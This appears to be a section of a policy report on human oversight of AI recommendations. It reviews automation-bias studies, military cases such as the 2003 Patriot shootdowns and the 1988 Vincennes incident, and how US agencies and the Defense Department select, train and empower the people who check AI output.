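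Even participants who considered the AI's recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the AI severely favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without AI.

The experiment's design partly explains this result. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so no choice among them was wrong, and the recommendation was a convenient tie-breaker. Participants might have resisted it more if they could see that the AI had passed over a stronger candidate. Most of them were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on the answer. The experiment shows how easily a recommendation can settle a close decision, but it does not measure how often people catch a clear mistake.

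### Why the results differ

The four studies of biased or mistaken output gave checkers very different material to work with:

| Study | Checkers | What they had besides the recommendation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff | The call and the county's records | Caught 43% of wrong mandatory marks and turned down fewer than 34% of right ones |
| White and colleagues (2015) | Passport officers and facial examiners | The applicant's photograph | Officers no better than untrained people; examiners 20 points better |
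| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and banking professionals | The same facts that the AI used | Followed the strongest advice about 55% of the time, but its bias still affected choices |
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | CVs of equal quality | Matched moderate bias and mostly followed severe bias |

Access to independent information probably matters most for catching errors. When a query wrongly returned zero, the family's history was still in the county's data system, where hotline staff could read it. The staff had also learned to judge calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore ask whether people who started after its introduction would do as well. A county that has used a score for ten years may have few staff left who worked without one.

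The professionals in the European experiment had no such advantage. By design, the AI used only attributes that participants could also see, so anyone who overrode it had no extra facts and could only weigh the same ones differently. The supply officer in the gearbox example had the same problem when the provisional view and the forecast came from the same records.

Some errors are also easier to see than others. Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how well the overseer can identify them and how effective the available interventions are. Anyone who opens the file can notice a missing family history, but even someone who studies a list of lookalikes carefully may not spot a wrong face. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that hotline staff might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted the display and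 stopped consulting the original data.

Prior beliefs affect which errors people notice. Researchers use the term selective adherence for following advice mainly when it fits what one already thinks. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the Joint Research Centre experiment, cites work on this by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who studied public-sector decisions. It also cites a study in which frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the AI that favoured men influenced male participants more than female ones.

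Checkers can therefore be good at catching errors in one direction and poor in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations but discounted mistakenly harsh ones. The hotline staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. They may have been more afraid of missing a child in danger than of making an unnecessary visit. A single catch rate would not show this difference, so an agency should count wrongly high and wrongly low scores separately.

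Feedback is harder to assess because none of these studies varied it. Passport officers rarely learn that they missed a match, because successful fraud usually stays hidden. This may be why years of practice did not help them. But feedback can also mislead people. In research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people who repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake relied on it less. That is useful if the algorithm is unreliable, but harmful if it is still more accurate than they are.

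Training and background may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias in a military group than in the general public.

The systems in these studies are mostly old or simple. The hotline tool dates from 2016 and the face-recognition software from 2015 or earlier. The European experiment used a standard statistical method on a small dataset, and the Washington team simulated its AI's recommendations. The results apply best to scores, ranked lists and short recommendations. None of these studies tested how well officials check a case summary or draft decision from a current language model, so the catch rates should not be applied to that work.

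### Case errors and pattern errors

A case error is a mistake about a particular person or object, such as a fraud flag that attaches someone else's wages to a claim. A checker may find it because the evidence is in the file or can be obtained. A pattern error is a fault in how a system treats many cases, such as a fraud score that flags people of one nationality more often than their actual rate of fraud justifies. It is visible only when many cases are examined together.

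The hotline and passport studies mainly concern case errors, while the hiring experiments concern pattern errors, which individual review unsurprisingly did little to correct. In the Washington experiment, each participant saw at most one round with moderate bias. Nobody could have known from that round alone whether the AI favoured White candidates in general or only that time.

Suppose a hiring system favours White candidates on three shortlists out of four, while a fair system would favour each group half the time. A recruiter who checks four shortlists might see three that favour White candidates, but a fair system would favour them on at least three of the four 31% of the time. After 20 shortlists, the recruiter might see 15 that favour White candidates. A fair system would favour them on at least 15 only about 2% of the time, so the recruiter would have good reason to suspect bias,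 but only if someone has kept count. If five recruiters have checked four shortlists each, none of them has enough evidence alone.

In real cases, applicants differ in their qualifications. Anyone comparing the groups has to allow for those differences, which takes more cases and usually some statistical skill.

Even a checker who knows about the bias cannot tell which recommendations it changed. If 75 of 100 shortlists favour White candidates, the bias has changed about 25 of those 75, and a recruiter who rejected them all would also overturn about 50 sound recommendations. The European participants similarly knew that their AI took gender and nationality into account, but not how any particular recommendation would have changed without them.

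Checkers can create pattern errors themselves. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, Alex Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones. Someone who reviewed these overrides one at a time might have found a plausible reason for each. An agency that checks only the software's output for bias would miss the pattern, so it has to compare final decisions as well.

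The right pattern can also be hard to establish. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses a hiring example to raise the question of whether an employer's human overseer must accept the software supplier's interpretation of fairness. One organisation may want equal selection rates for each group, while another wants equal treatment of equally qualified people. A caseworker can look up whether a person was on benefit in March, but whether a 10% difference in flag rates between two groups is an error depends on a standard that the agency must choose. Until it chooses one, nobody can calculate a catch rate for errors of this kind.

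## How military personnel respond to right and wrong AI advice

In one study, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, abandoned a correct answer to follow an AI system's wrong advice about whether an aircraft was friendly less than half as often as civilians of similar age. The study's headline percentages understate how often this error occurred, and its design could not show that military training explains the difference. The crews in two real shootdowns also had much less to check the system against than the cadets did.

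### The aircraft-identification task

The cadets did a task that Horowitz and Kahn had given in 2022 to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants looked at a picture of an aeroplane and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The two sides' aeroplanes differed in the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

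Participants practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which some features were partly hidden. In the last five, which were harder, a feature could be hidden completely.

After each first answer, a "team member" usually offered an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied three things about this advice:

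- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
- whether the advice was right

In about one round in nine no advice arrived, and the first answer stood.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the likelihood of a change depended on a person's background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people near the average score, who knew a little about AI, and fell to 16% for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge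 rely on it too much, and the best informed know when to question it.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it seems, because the percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The study's appendix has a more direct measure for people who had done poorly in practice. About half of the changes that AI advice prompted made the answer right among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. However, few people were at the top of the knowledge scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

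People who were less skilled at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who had got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

### Cadets and comparable civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

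To count errors, they used only the five easier rounds, in which a participant could always work out the right answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as not following right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
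| Predicted chance of this switch when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of rounds with either right or wrong AI advice, not of rounds with wrong advice alone. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds in total, and AI advice came in about 44% of rounds, which gives roughly 519 easier rounds with advice. The study's total of 516 therefore seems to cover all of them. The same calculation for civilians gives about 1,580, close to the 1,592 in the table.

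By design, about half of the advice was wrong. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model restricted to wrong AI advice, and it gives error rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. These are about twice the headline figures and are better measures of how often a wrong recommendation will mislead a checker. The counts give nearly the same rates, 7.8% (20 errors in about 258 rounds with wrong advice) and 18% (143 in about 796). The cadets' rate of 8.3% is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%.

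Even these figures leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. If participants' first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets would contradict 77 out of 100 wrong recommendations at first, then switch to the AI's answer on about 8, so they would catch 69. Civilians would contradict 52, switch on 18 and catch 34. These catch rates are rough estimates because the practice rounds had no time limit. But they suggest that most of the wrong recommendations that cadets missed would have got through because the cadets had misread the aircraft on their own.

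The figures of about 45% for rejecting right advice need more caution. They also seem to be shares of all the rounds with AI advice. If only about half of that advice was right, the cadets' 229 cases and the civilians' 718 would each be nearly 90% of their group's rounds with right advice. So many people are unlikely to have refused a correction, so the count probably includes everyone who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

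The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. They still conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice. Neither conclusion is reliable if the figure combines refusal with agreement. The study therefore does not provide a usable false rejection rate.

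#### How cadets responded to a tested adviser

Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made little difference to them. The civilians hardly responded to either the testing status or the type of adviser.

The researchers regard this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. In the experiment, however, trusting the adviser described as well tested did not help the cadets, because the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice separately and that adviser was right no more often than the other. Trusting a system more because it is described as well tested is sensible in a unit that receives honest test results, but it could make an officer easier to mislead with a supplier's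 exaggerated claims.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes the cadets as looking at the tool's own confidence indicators. The cadets saw a sentence about the adviser's testing, not a score showing how sure the system was about a particular aircraft, so the experiment did not test whether cadets can use such a score.

An AI that is wrong half the time is also a poor stand-in for one that an army would field. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system identify the last 200 aircraft correctly may be less alert to its next mistake than a cadet who is new to it.

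### Does training explain the difference?

The Defense One headline overstates the evidence. The researchers did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. They suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions makes appropriate reliance more likely, but say they cannot definitively prove it.

The cadets' greater skill at the task is an alternative explanation. The civilians scored 52% in practice, when guessing would score about 50%, which suggests that many of them could barely do the task. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice, especially from an adviser that has been extensively tested. Some of what the study counts as automation bias may therefore have been reasonable decisions to accept advice that turned out to be wrong.

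The researchers reply that the gap remains when their model adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. This is a fair reply, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably misses some of the difference. In the same model, once cadets are separated from civilians, people with more AI background are no less likely to follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets, because participants who knew more about AI should then have done better. The model might miss a curved relationship like the one in the 2022 survey, but the protection could also have come from the academy's selection of applicants, military training unrelated to AI, or greater effort.

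The two groups are also hard to compare because the civilians took part in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. The researchers argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person probably still knows little about AI. Yet they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. About 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full 2022 sample. A new survey of civilian students would show how much of the gap between the two groups comes from the difference in dates.

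Nationality might matter too. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets attended an American academy, but the model does not adjust for country. Also, fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered to take part.

Even if training explains the result, the result may not apply to other military checking. Participants had seconds to identify each aircraft, which is closer to air defence than to a planned strike, where an officer can request more information. The study also measured only errors of commission. Participants could answer only once in the control rounds, so the researchers could not see errors of omission, where someone misses something because the AI gave no advice. Experience may not help with these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more of them than inexperienced pilots.

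Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but he still sees the result as a reason to think that training against automation bias could work. It is reasonable to try such training and measure the results, but not to assume that a unit already resists wrong advice as well as the cadets did.

### What senior officers say they trust

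In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare senior officers for higher command (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The study used a conjoint experiment, in which each person rates a series of invented cases. The researcher randomly changes several features of the cases at once to estimate how much each feature affects the rating.

The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. They rated their trust in nine versions of it, which varied in purpose, precision, autonomy, effects on civilians and soldiers, contribution to the mission, regulation and other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings included:

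| Feature | Higher trust | Lower trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Maximum: 0.70 | Moderate: 0.59 |
| Autonomy | Control shared with a human: 0.68 | Fully autonomous: 0.59 |
| Civilian deaths | – | Highest number: 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. Neither where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) nor which other countries used it made a clear difference. The officers rated AI under manual control lower than AI that shared control with a human, so they did not always prefer more human involvement.

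Lushenko argues that these results contradict the idea that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results do suggest that officers set conditions for using AI, but the officers had no recommendation to check, so the experiment could not show whether they would notice a wrong one. Stated trust can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the European hiring and lending experiment, professionals who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. At exactly 95%, five in every 100 recommendations would still be wrong, and the officer's conditions for trust would not help anyone identify them.

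Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep or anxiety of a crisis. Its questions were also about a whole technology rather than a single decision. *Trust but verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute article by Lushenko, mentions research on Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI but calls it more descriptive than experimental.

Giving the West Point task to the people who would do most of the checking would be more informative than another survey of attitudes. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers. Analysts and weapon operators could do the same task with the outputs they normally see, and researchers could count how many wrong ones they accept.

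### Patriot in 2003: a wrong track and little else to go on

In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Americans assumed the plane was an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks air-defence systems. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery but caused no casualties. About a week after that, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) calculates that these three friendly-fire incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the conflict.

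The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, longer than the cadets had, but the cadets could compare the picture with a guide. A Patriot operator had to judge a radar track by its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal, and the Patriot system itself supplied this information.

Operators sometimes received bad information. A Defense Science Board task force found in 2005 that the system for distinguishing friendly from hostile aircraft had performed poorly, a problem that had already appeared in training exercises. Ding describes a different fault in the F/A-18 case. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. Examining that track more carefully would not have shown an operator that the missile did not exist.

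These conditions are closer to the experiment's five harder rounds, in which a hidden feature could make the right answer impossible to confirm. The West Point researchers therefore excluded those rounds from their count of errors. Their 8.3% is the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice when they could have checked it, so it should not be used as an estimate for a Patriot crew.

Putting a person in charge of the final step did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown either. Breaking Defense reports that it came after the Army had introduced measures intended to put humans firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, argues that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system".

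Hawley and Ding also blame the way the Army bought the system. The developers postponed most testing with operators until the design was nearly complete, when changes were expensive. By then the Army was relying on crews to compensate for faults they might not be able to see. Training could have taught crews that false tracks occur, but they would also have needed another source of information to identify one.

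The Army's instructions to favour automatic operation also contributed to the Patriot errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* distinguishes an individual's automation bias from procedures that require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Its participants worked alone and without such orders, so a unit whose personnel were as careful as the cadets could still repeat those errors.

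### Vincennes in 1988: did the crew reject the right answer?

The Navy's AEGIS system can do much the same things as Patriot, but Navy doctrine favoured human decisions, according to Kahn and colleagues. They report that several qualified sailors helped identify a track even when the system could do so automatically.

Distrust of a system does not necessarily make a crew slower to fire, and can itself lead to a dangerous default. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and the right response does not arrive, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual dates from three years after the USS Vincennes incident, so it cannot explain what happened there.

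*What is Human in Judgment?* treats the attack on the Iranian airliner as a case of algorithm aversion, but Ding's account makes that interpretation doubtful. The crew reported the climbing airliner as descending. AEGIS had accurate altitude data, but its display did not show whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with similar systems, had argued for an indicator of altitude change when the contractor was developing AEGIS in the 1970s.

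There may also have been a mix-up over track numbers. The Vincennes was following the airliner as track 4474, while the USS Sides, a ship working with it, had entered the airliner as 4131. AEGIS may have automatically kept 4131 for the airliner and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Ding treats this as possible, not proven. Another explanation is that someone mistook the falling distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

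The crew's mistake was to believe the system if the track number changed, or to misread it if someone confused distance with altitude. Neither is a deliberate rejection of correct advice. Investigators at the time put more weight on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, which may have led them to misinterpret what they saw. Later studies challenged that view and attributed the errors to information overload and awkward displays.

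The remedy depends on the explanation. If the number on the screen belonged to another aircraft, encouraging the crew to trust AEGIS more would not have helped. An altitude indicator and a warning about reassigned track numbers would have given them a better chance.

Sometimes an organisation can decide in advance whether its personnel should rely on an automated system. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Pilots still monitor the launch closely. This rule works because catapult launches are similar enough for the Navy to test whether the pilot or the computer does better. There is much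 less opportunity for such testing when personnel face an unidentified aircraft in a war zone.

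## Choosing and qualifying checkers

An agency covered by the EU's AI Act must assign oversight to people who have competence, training, authority and support. A job title does not prove that someone has any of these, and the passport officers' results suggest that long service does not either. An organisation therefore has to establish that each named checker has all four for the particular system they will oversee.

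### Subject expert or AI specialist

For most recommendations, it is better to teach a subject expert how the system fails than to teach an AI expert the work. Context and mission fit depend on facts that only people in the job tend to notice. The hotline staff had learned to judge calls before the risk score existed, and Chris Rudge suspected the invented book in Deloitte's report because he knew what its supposed author works on. A caseworker can probably also learn the known failures of one fraud score in a few days, while an engineer would need months to learn benefit law and how to recognise an odd claim.

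Some faults are hard to see without technical knowledge. An AI specialist would ask what a score means and whether the model has changed, but a caseworker may not realise that a score of 80 is a rank rather than a probability, or that the supplier replaced the model last week.

General knowledge of AI seems to protect people from following wrong advice less than one might expect. In the West Point study, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, after accounting for whether they were cadets or civilians. A checker mostly needs to know how the specific system they are checking fails, and even an AI specialist has to learn this when new to the system.

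A pair is better when a single case may require both kinds of knowledge. In the gearbox example, the supply officer knows about the deployment, but it takes someone who understands the model to judge whether rerunning the forecast would be meaningful. Pairs also make sense for a new system that has no list of known failures yet, or one whose role keeps changing. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference that staff decide "daily and weekly" what AI agents may do on their own. A checker there could be relying on training that is a month out of date.

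Using two checkers costs more, and each may leave the work to the other. Asking them different questions and letting only one decide reduces that risk. For routine fraud flags, it is cheaper to have one caseworker check each flag, with one AI specialist available to all the caseworkers.

### What the Pentagon's AI work roles cover

A US command might hope to find a ready-made checker in DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework*, the Defense Department's catalogue of 74 work roles in cyber and related fields. Each role has a definition and a representative list of tasks, knowledge, skills and abilities. Five roles are specific to AI. The AI/Machine Learning Specialist (code 623) designs, develops and modifies AI applications. The task lists for the other four, DoD's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, *AI Adoption Specialist* and *AI Innovation Leader*, come a little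 closer to checking:

| Role | Main work | Nearest task to checking a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Test & Evaluation Specialist (672) | Plans and runs tests, measures reliability and security, reports the results | Tests how users interact with AI |
| AI Risk & Ethics Specialist (733) | Assesses and documents technical and societal risks | Helps find ways for users to report concerns |
| AI Adoption Specialist (753) | Prepares training, gathers feedback, supports change | Makes people aware of AI's limitations |
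| AI Innovation Leader (902) | Sets strategy and policy, oversees budgets and staffing | Monitors how the organisation uses AI (optional) |

None of these four lists includes deciding whether an individual recommendation should go ahead in live operations. The test specialist's list includes "provide quality assurance of AI products throughout their lifecycle". A commander could stretch that to cover a sample of live outputs, but the task is to assure the product as a whole. In the terms used earlier, these people are testers, monitors and managers.

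The lists also separate core items from additional ones, which DoD (2025) describes in its guidance as optional and having little or no influence on successful performance. Knowledge of "the organization's core business/mission processes" is an additional item for roles 672, 733 and 753, and is core only for the Innovation Leader. But nobody can judge mission fit without this knowledge, so a commander who makes a test specialist the checker for a targeting tool should add it as a requirement.

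These specialists could still help checkers by supplying a list of known failures and a course that teaches it. Identifying and reporting failure modes is a core task of role 733, and developing training materials is part of role 753.

#### How someone qualifies

The procedure in DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023), known as manual 8140.03, is a better model for checkers than the roles themselves. A civilian employee or service member has to do the following:

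1. **Show knowledge within nine months of assignment**, through education, training or a certification. Training must cover at least 70% of the role's core content. In some cases, experience can count instead.
2. **Show ability on the job within twelve months.** This includes, where applicable, a structured and documented period of supervised work. The organisation may also test people in realistic simulations.
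3. **Keep up to date**, with at least 20 hours of professional development a year.

People who have not yet qualified may do the work only under the direct observation of a qualified person. If they miss a deadline, they must leave those duties. A senior official can waive the requirements only for severe operational or personnel constraints, with a written justification. A waiver normally lasts no more than six months, and a second cannot immediately follow it.

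A unit that borrows this procedure should tighten two of its requirements. Contractors need the knowledge part when they start, but they need the on-the-job part only if their contract requires it, so a contracted checker could begin with a certificate and no supervised cases. Checkers can also meet the 20-hour requirement through webcasts or membership of a professional society, neither of which shows that they can still recognise a wrong recommendation. The manual lets commands set stricter requirements.

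The department has not yet applied the procedure fully to its own AI roles. People in data and AI roles have until 15 February 2028 to meet the knowledge requirement, according to *DoD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a briefing from the chief information officer's staff. *DoD 8140 Supplemental Guidance* (DoD CIO, 2025), which publishes approved courses and certifications, describes itself as covering IT, cybersecurity and supporting roles.

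#### The Army's AI officers

The Army created 49B, a career field for AI and machine learning officers, on 31 October 2025. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reports that serving officers could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and that those selected would change field by 1 October. The Army favours applicants with strong technical or academic backgrounds and may later admit warrant officers.

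The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) describes graduate-level training and practical work in "building, deploying, and maintaining" AI systems. It does not list checking other people's recommendations as a duty. An officer in this field (49B) would be a good technical member of a pair of checkers, for instance alongside the supply officer. The same officer would have a conflict of interest as the only checker, because the field exists to speed up the Army's adoption of AI.

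#### A workforce the Pentagon could not count

GAO found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Defense Department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had drawn up the five AI roles but had not entered their codes in its personnel systems, decided which tasks were essential, or developed a qualification programme for them. Nobody was formally responsible for finishing the work, and there was no timetable. In interviews two years earlier, 11 of 16 defence organisations gave the lack of a definition as a reason for not having begun their own AI workforce strategies.

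Officials told GAO that they were waiting for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, to finish its own work on AI jobs. GAO replied that the department could carry on in the meantime.

Progress since then has been slow. In August 2024 the department promised to enter the codes by September 2026 and finish defining the workforce by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. It lists two of its three recommendations as open and the third, on making workforce plans consistent, as partly addressed. The deputy secretary moved the office in charge under the research and engineering branch in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Isnor still shows the office as responsible for the data and AI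 roles, which now number eleven.

Completing this work would help a command find testers and risk specialists. It would probably not help the command find its checkers, because a definition based on the specialist roles leaves out the supply officer with the gearbox forecast and the headquarters officer with the list of launchers. A command has to list its checkers itself, by going through its AI systems and writing down who decides on each one's output.

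### Civil job standards

Congress required OPM to create a federal job series for AI or update an existing one. GAO reports that OPM studied the question and decided against a separate series because AI work occurs in many occupations. OPM instead issued lists of AI competencies and guidance on classifying posts.

That decision suits checking, which is also done in many occupations. OPM has since surveyed federal civil engineers and their supervisors about which AI competencies their work requires, and agencies may use the results for engineering posts that involve AI. The survey applies the subject-expert approach to a whole profession. An agency could do the same for benefits caseworkers and include the ability to recognise a wrong flag among the competencies.

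Newer standards are aimed at technical staff. In April 2026 OPM replaced its qualification standards for federal IT specialists. Its new *Competency-Based Qualification Standard for Information Technology Management Series, 2210* sets proficiency levels for each grade, and Kupor's *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard* (2026) gives matching guidance on titles and grading. Neither applies to caseworkers, who are in a different series. OPM may soon have a chance to change that. Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026) reports that OPM will eventually review more than 600 series to update their skill requirements.

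The UK, Canada and Australia do not seem to have a published job standard for checkers either. Canada ties its training requirements to the system's impact level. This has an advantage over a job standard because the requirements apply to anyone who works with the system, whatever their title.

### What to teach, and what has evidence behind it

The best-supported step is to test candidates on the task itself before training them. Neither experience nor training predicted which passport officers were good at comparing faces, so an agency that picks checkers by grade or years of service may well pick the wrong people. It would learn more by testing candidates on twenty old cases with known answers.

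Training can then start with the system's known failures. For the fraud score, these might include wages that belong to someone else with the same name, payroll records that stop at the end of the year, and call notes that the software does not read. For each failure, the trainee learns which record would reveal it. The research on repeated mistakes gives some reason to think that such training changes behaviour, though trainees may also start to distrust the system where it is reliable.

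The next part of training is practice on cases where the AI's recommendation is known to be wrong. Trainees should decide before they learn the answer, then find any record they missed. Live work often doesn't teach this, because many missed errors are never discovered. Such practice plausibly helps, but this is unproven, because neither the face examiners' results nor the cadets' isolate the effect of training.

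Trainees also need practice in accepting sound advice. If every training case contains an error, they learn to reject the system's advice. In some cases, the system should be right and the trainee's first view likely to be wrong, such as when a flag is based on a payroll record that is easy to overlook. The European hiring and banking experiment shows the need for this practice, but none of the studies described here tested whether it cures the habit of ignoring useful advice.

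Trainers should also tell caseworkers how the practice set differs from the real queue. If half the flags are wrong in practice sets but only one in ten is wrong in the real queue, caseworkers may go back to work expecting far too many errors.

Nobody has established how often checkers should requalify. The recurring proficiency tests that biometric examiners take are a reasonable precedent, and a year is a convenient interval. Changes to the system or its cases matter more than the time since the last test, because a new model version, a new data source or a new group of claimants can immediately make a checker's knowledge out of date. Each such change should trigger at least a short retest.

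### Giving the checker real authority

As well as good judgement, a checker should have the power to stop a wrong recommendation at once, without anyone else's permission. A manager can test this by asking the checker to hold a dummy claim and seeing whether the letter still goes out. The manager should also compare the rules for agreeing with those for disagreeing. The Allegheny hotline required a supervisor's approval to disagree, which made disagreeing more trouble than agreeing. An agency may have good reasons for that when a child could be in danger, but it has fewer when the action is to stop someone's benefit.

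Access to source records now has legal consequences in US federal hiring. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum of August 2026, sets out which uses of AI are generally not high-impact. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that an AI summary of a candidate generally falls outside the high-impact rules if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. If officials approve the summary without reviewing the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. An official without a login for the application files cannot do that review. In a military unit, the obstacle is more likely to be the lack of a security clearance. A supply officer without access to the network that carries deployment orders would have approved the gearbox forecast.

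The same memorandum encourages agencies to use AI to bring the average time to hire down to 80 days. That is a sensible aim, but it gives a manager with an 80-day target a reason to resent a careful checker. Protection from penalties therefore has to be specific. The agency should state in writing that a checker's appraisal will not count how many recommendations they clear or stop, because such counts can make someone who correctly stops ten wrong flags in a morning look slower than their colleagues. It can instead judge checkers by their results on test cases.

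Independence is harder to arrange. The people who gain from approval may include the manager whose budget assumes the savings, as Robodebt's did, the official who bought the system, and the supplier. None of them should write the checker's appraisal or be able to take the checker off the job. But someone outside the battalion knows less about its vehicles and orders, so it is usually better to leave the checker in the unit and have someone outside it write the appraisal. A small office that can't do this could have a neighbouring office review some of its accepted recommendations.

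### A sample qualification record

The record below is for an invented caseworker and the fraud score used in earlier examples. Each entry is something another person could verify.

| Requirement | What the organisation checks | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | System, version and approved use | Fraud score, version 4.2. Choosing claims to review, not suspending payments |
| Competence | Decisions made without the system | Decided 30 old claims unaided; matched the confirmed outcome in 27 |
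| Competence | Practice on right and wrong flags | Stopped 15 of 20 wrong flags and 2 of 20 right ones |
| Training | Known failures of this system | Explained all six on the current list and named the record that reveals each |
| Training | Supervised work | Checked 50 live flags under observation by a qualified colleague |
| Authority | Power to stop | Held a dummy claim without approval; no letter went out |
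| Authority | Independence and protection | Head of appeals writes the appraisal; no target for flags cleared or stopped |
| Support | Access to source records | Opened payroll data, call notes and letters with own login |
| Support | Someone to ask | Named AI specialist and named legal adviser |
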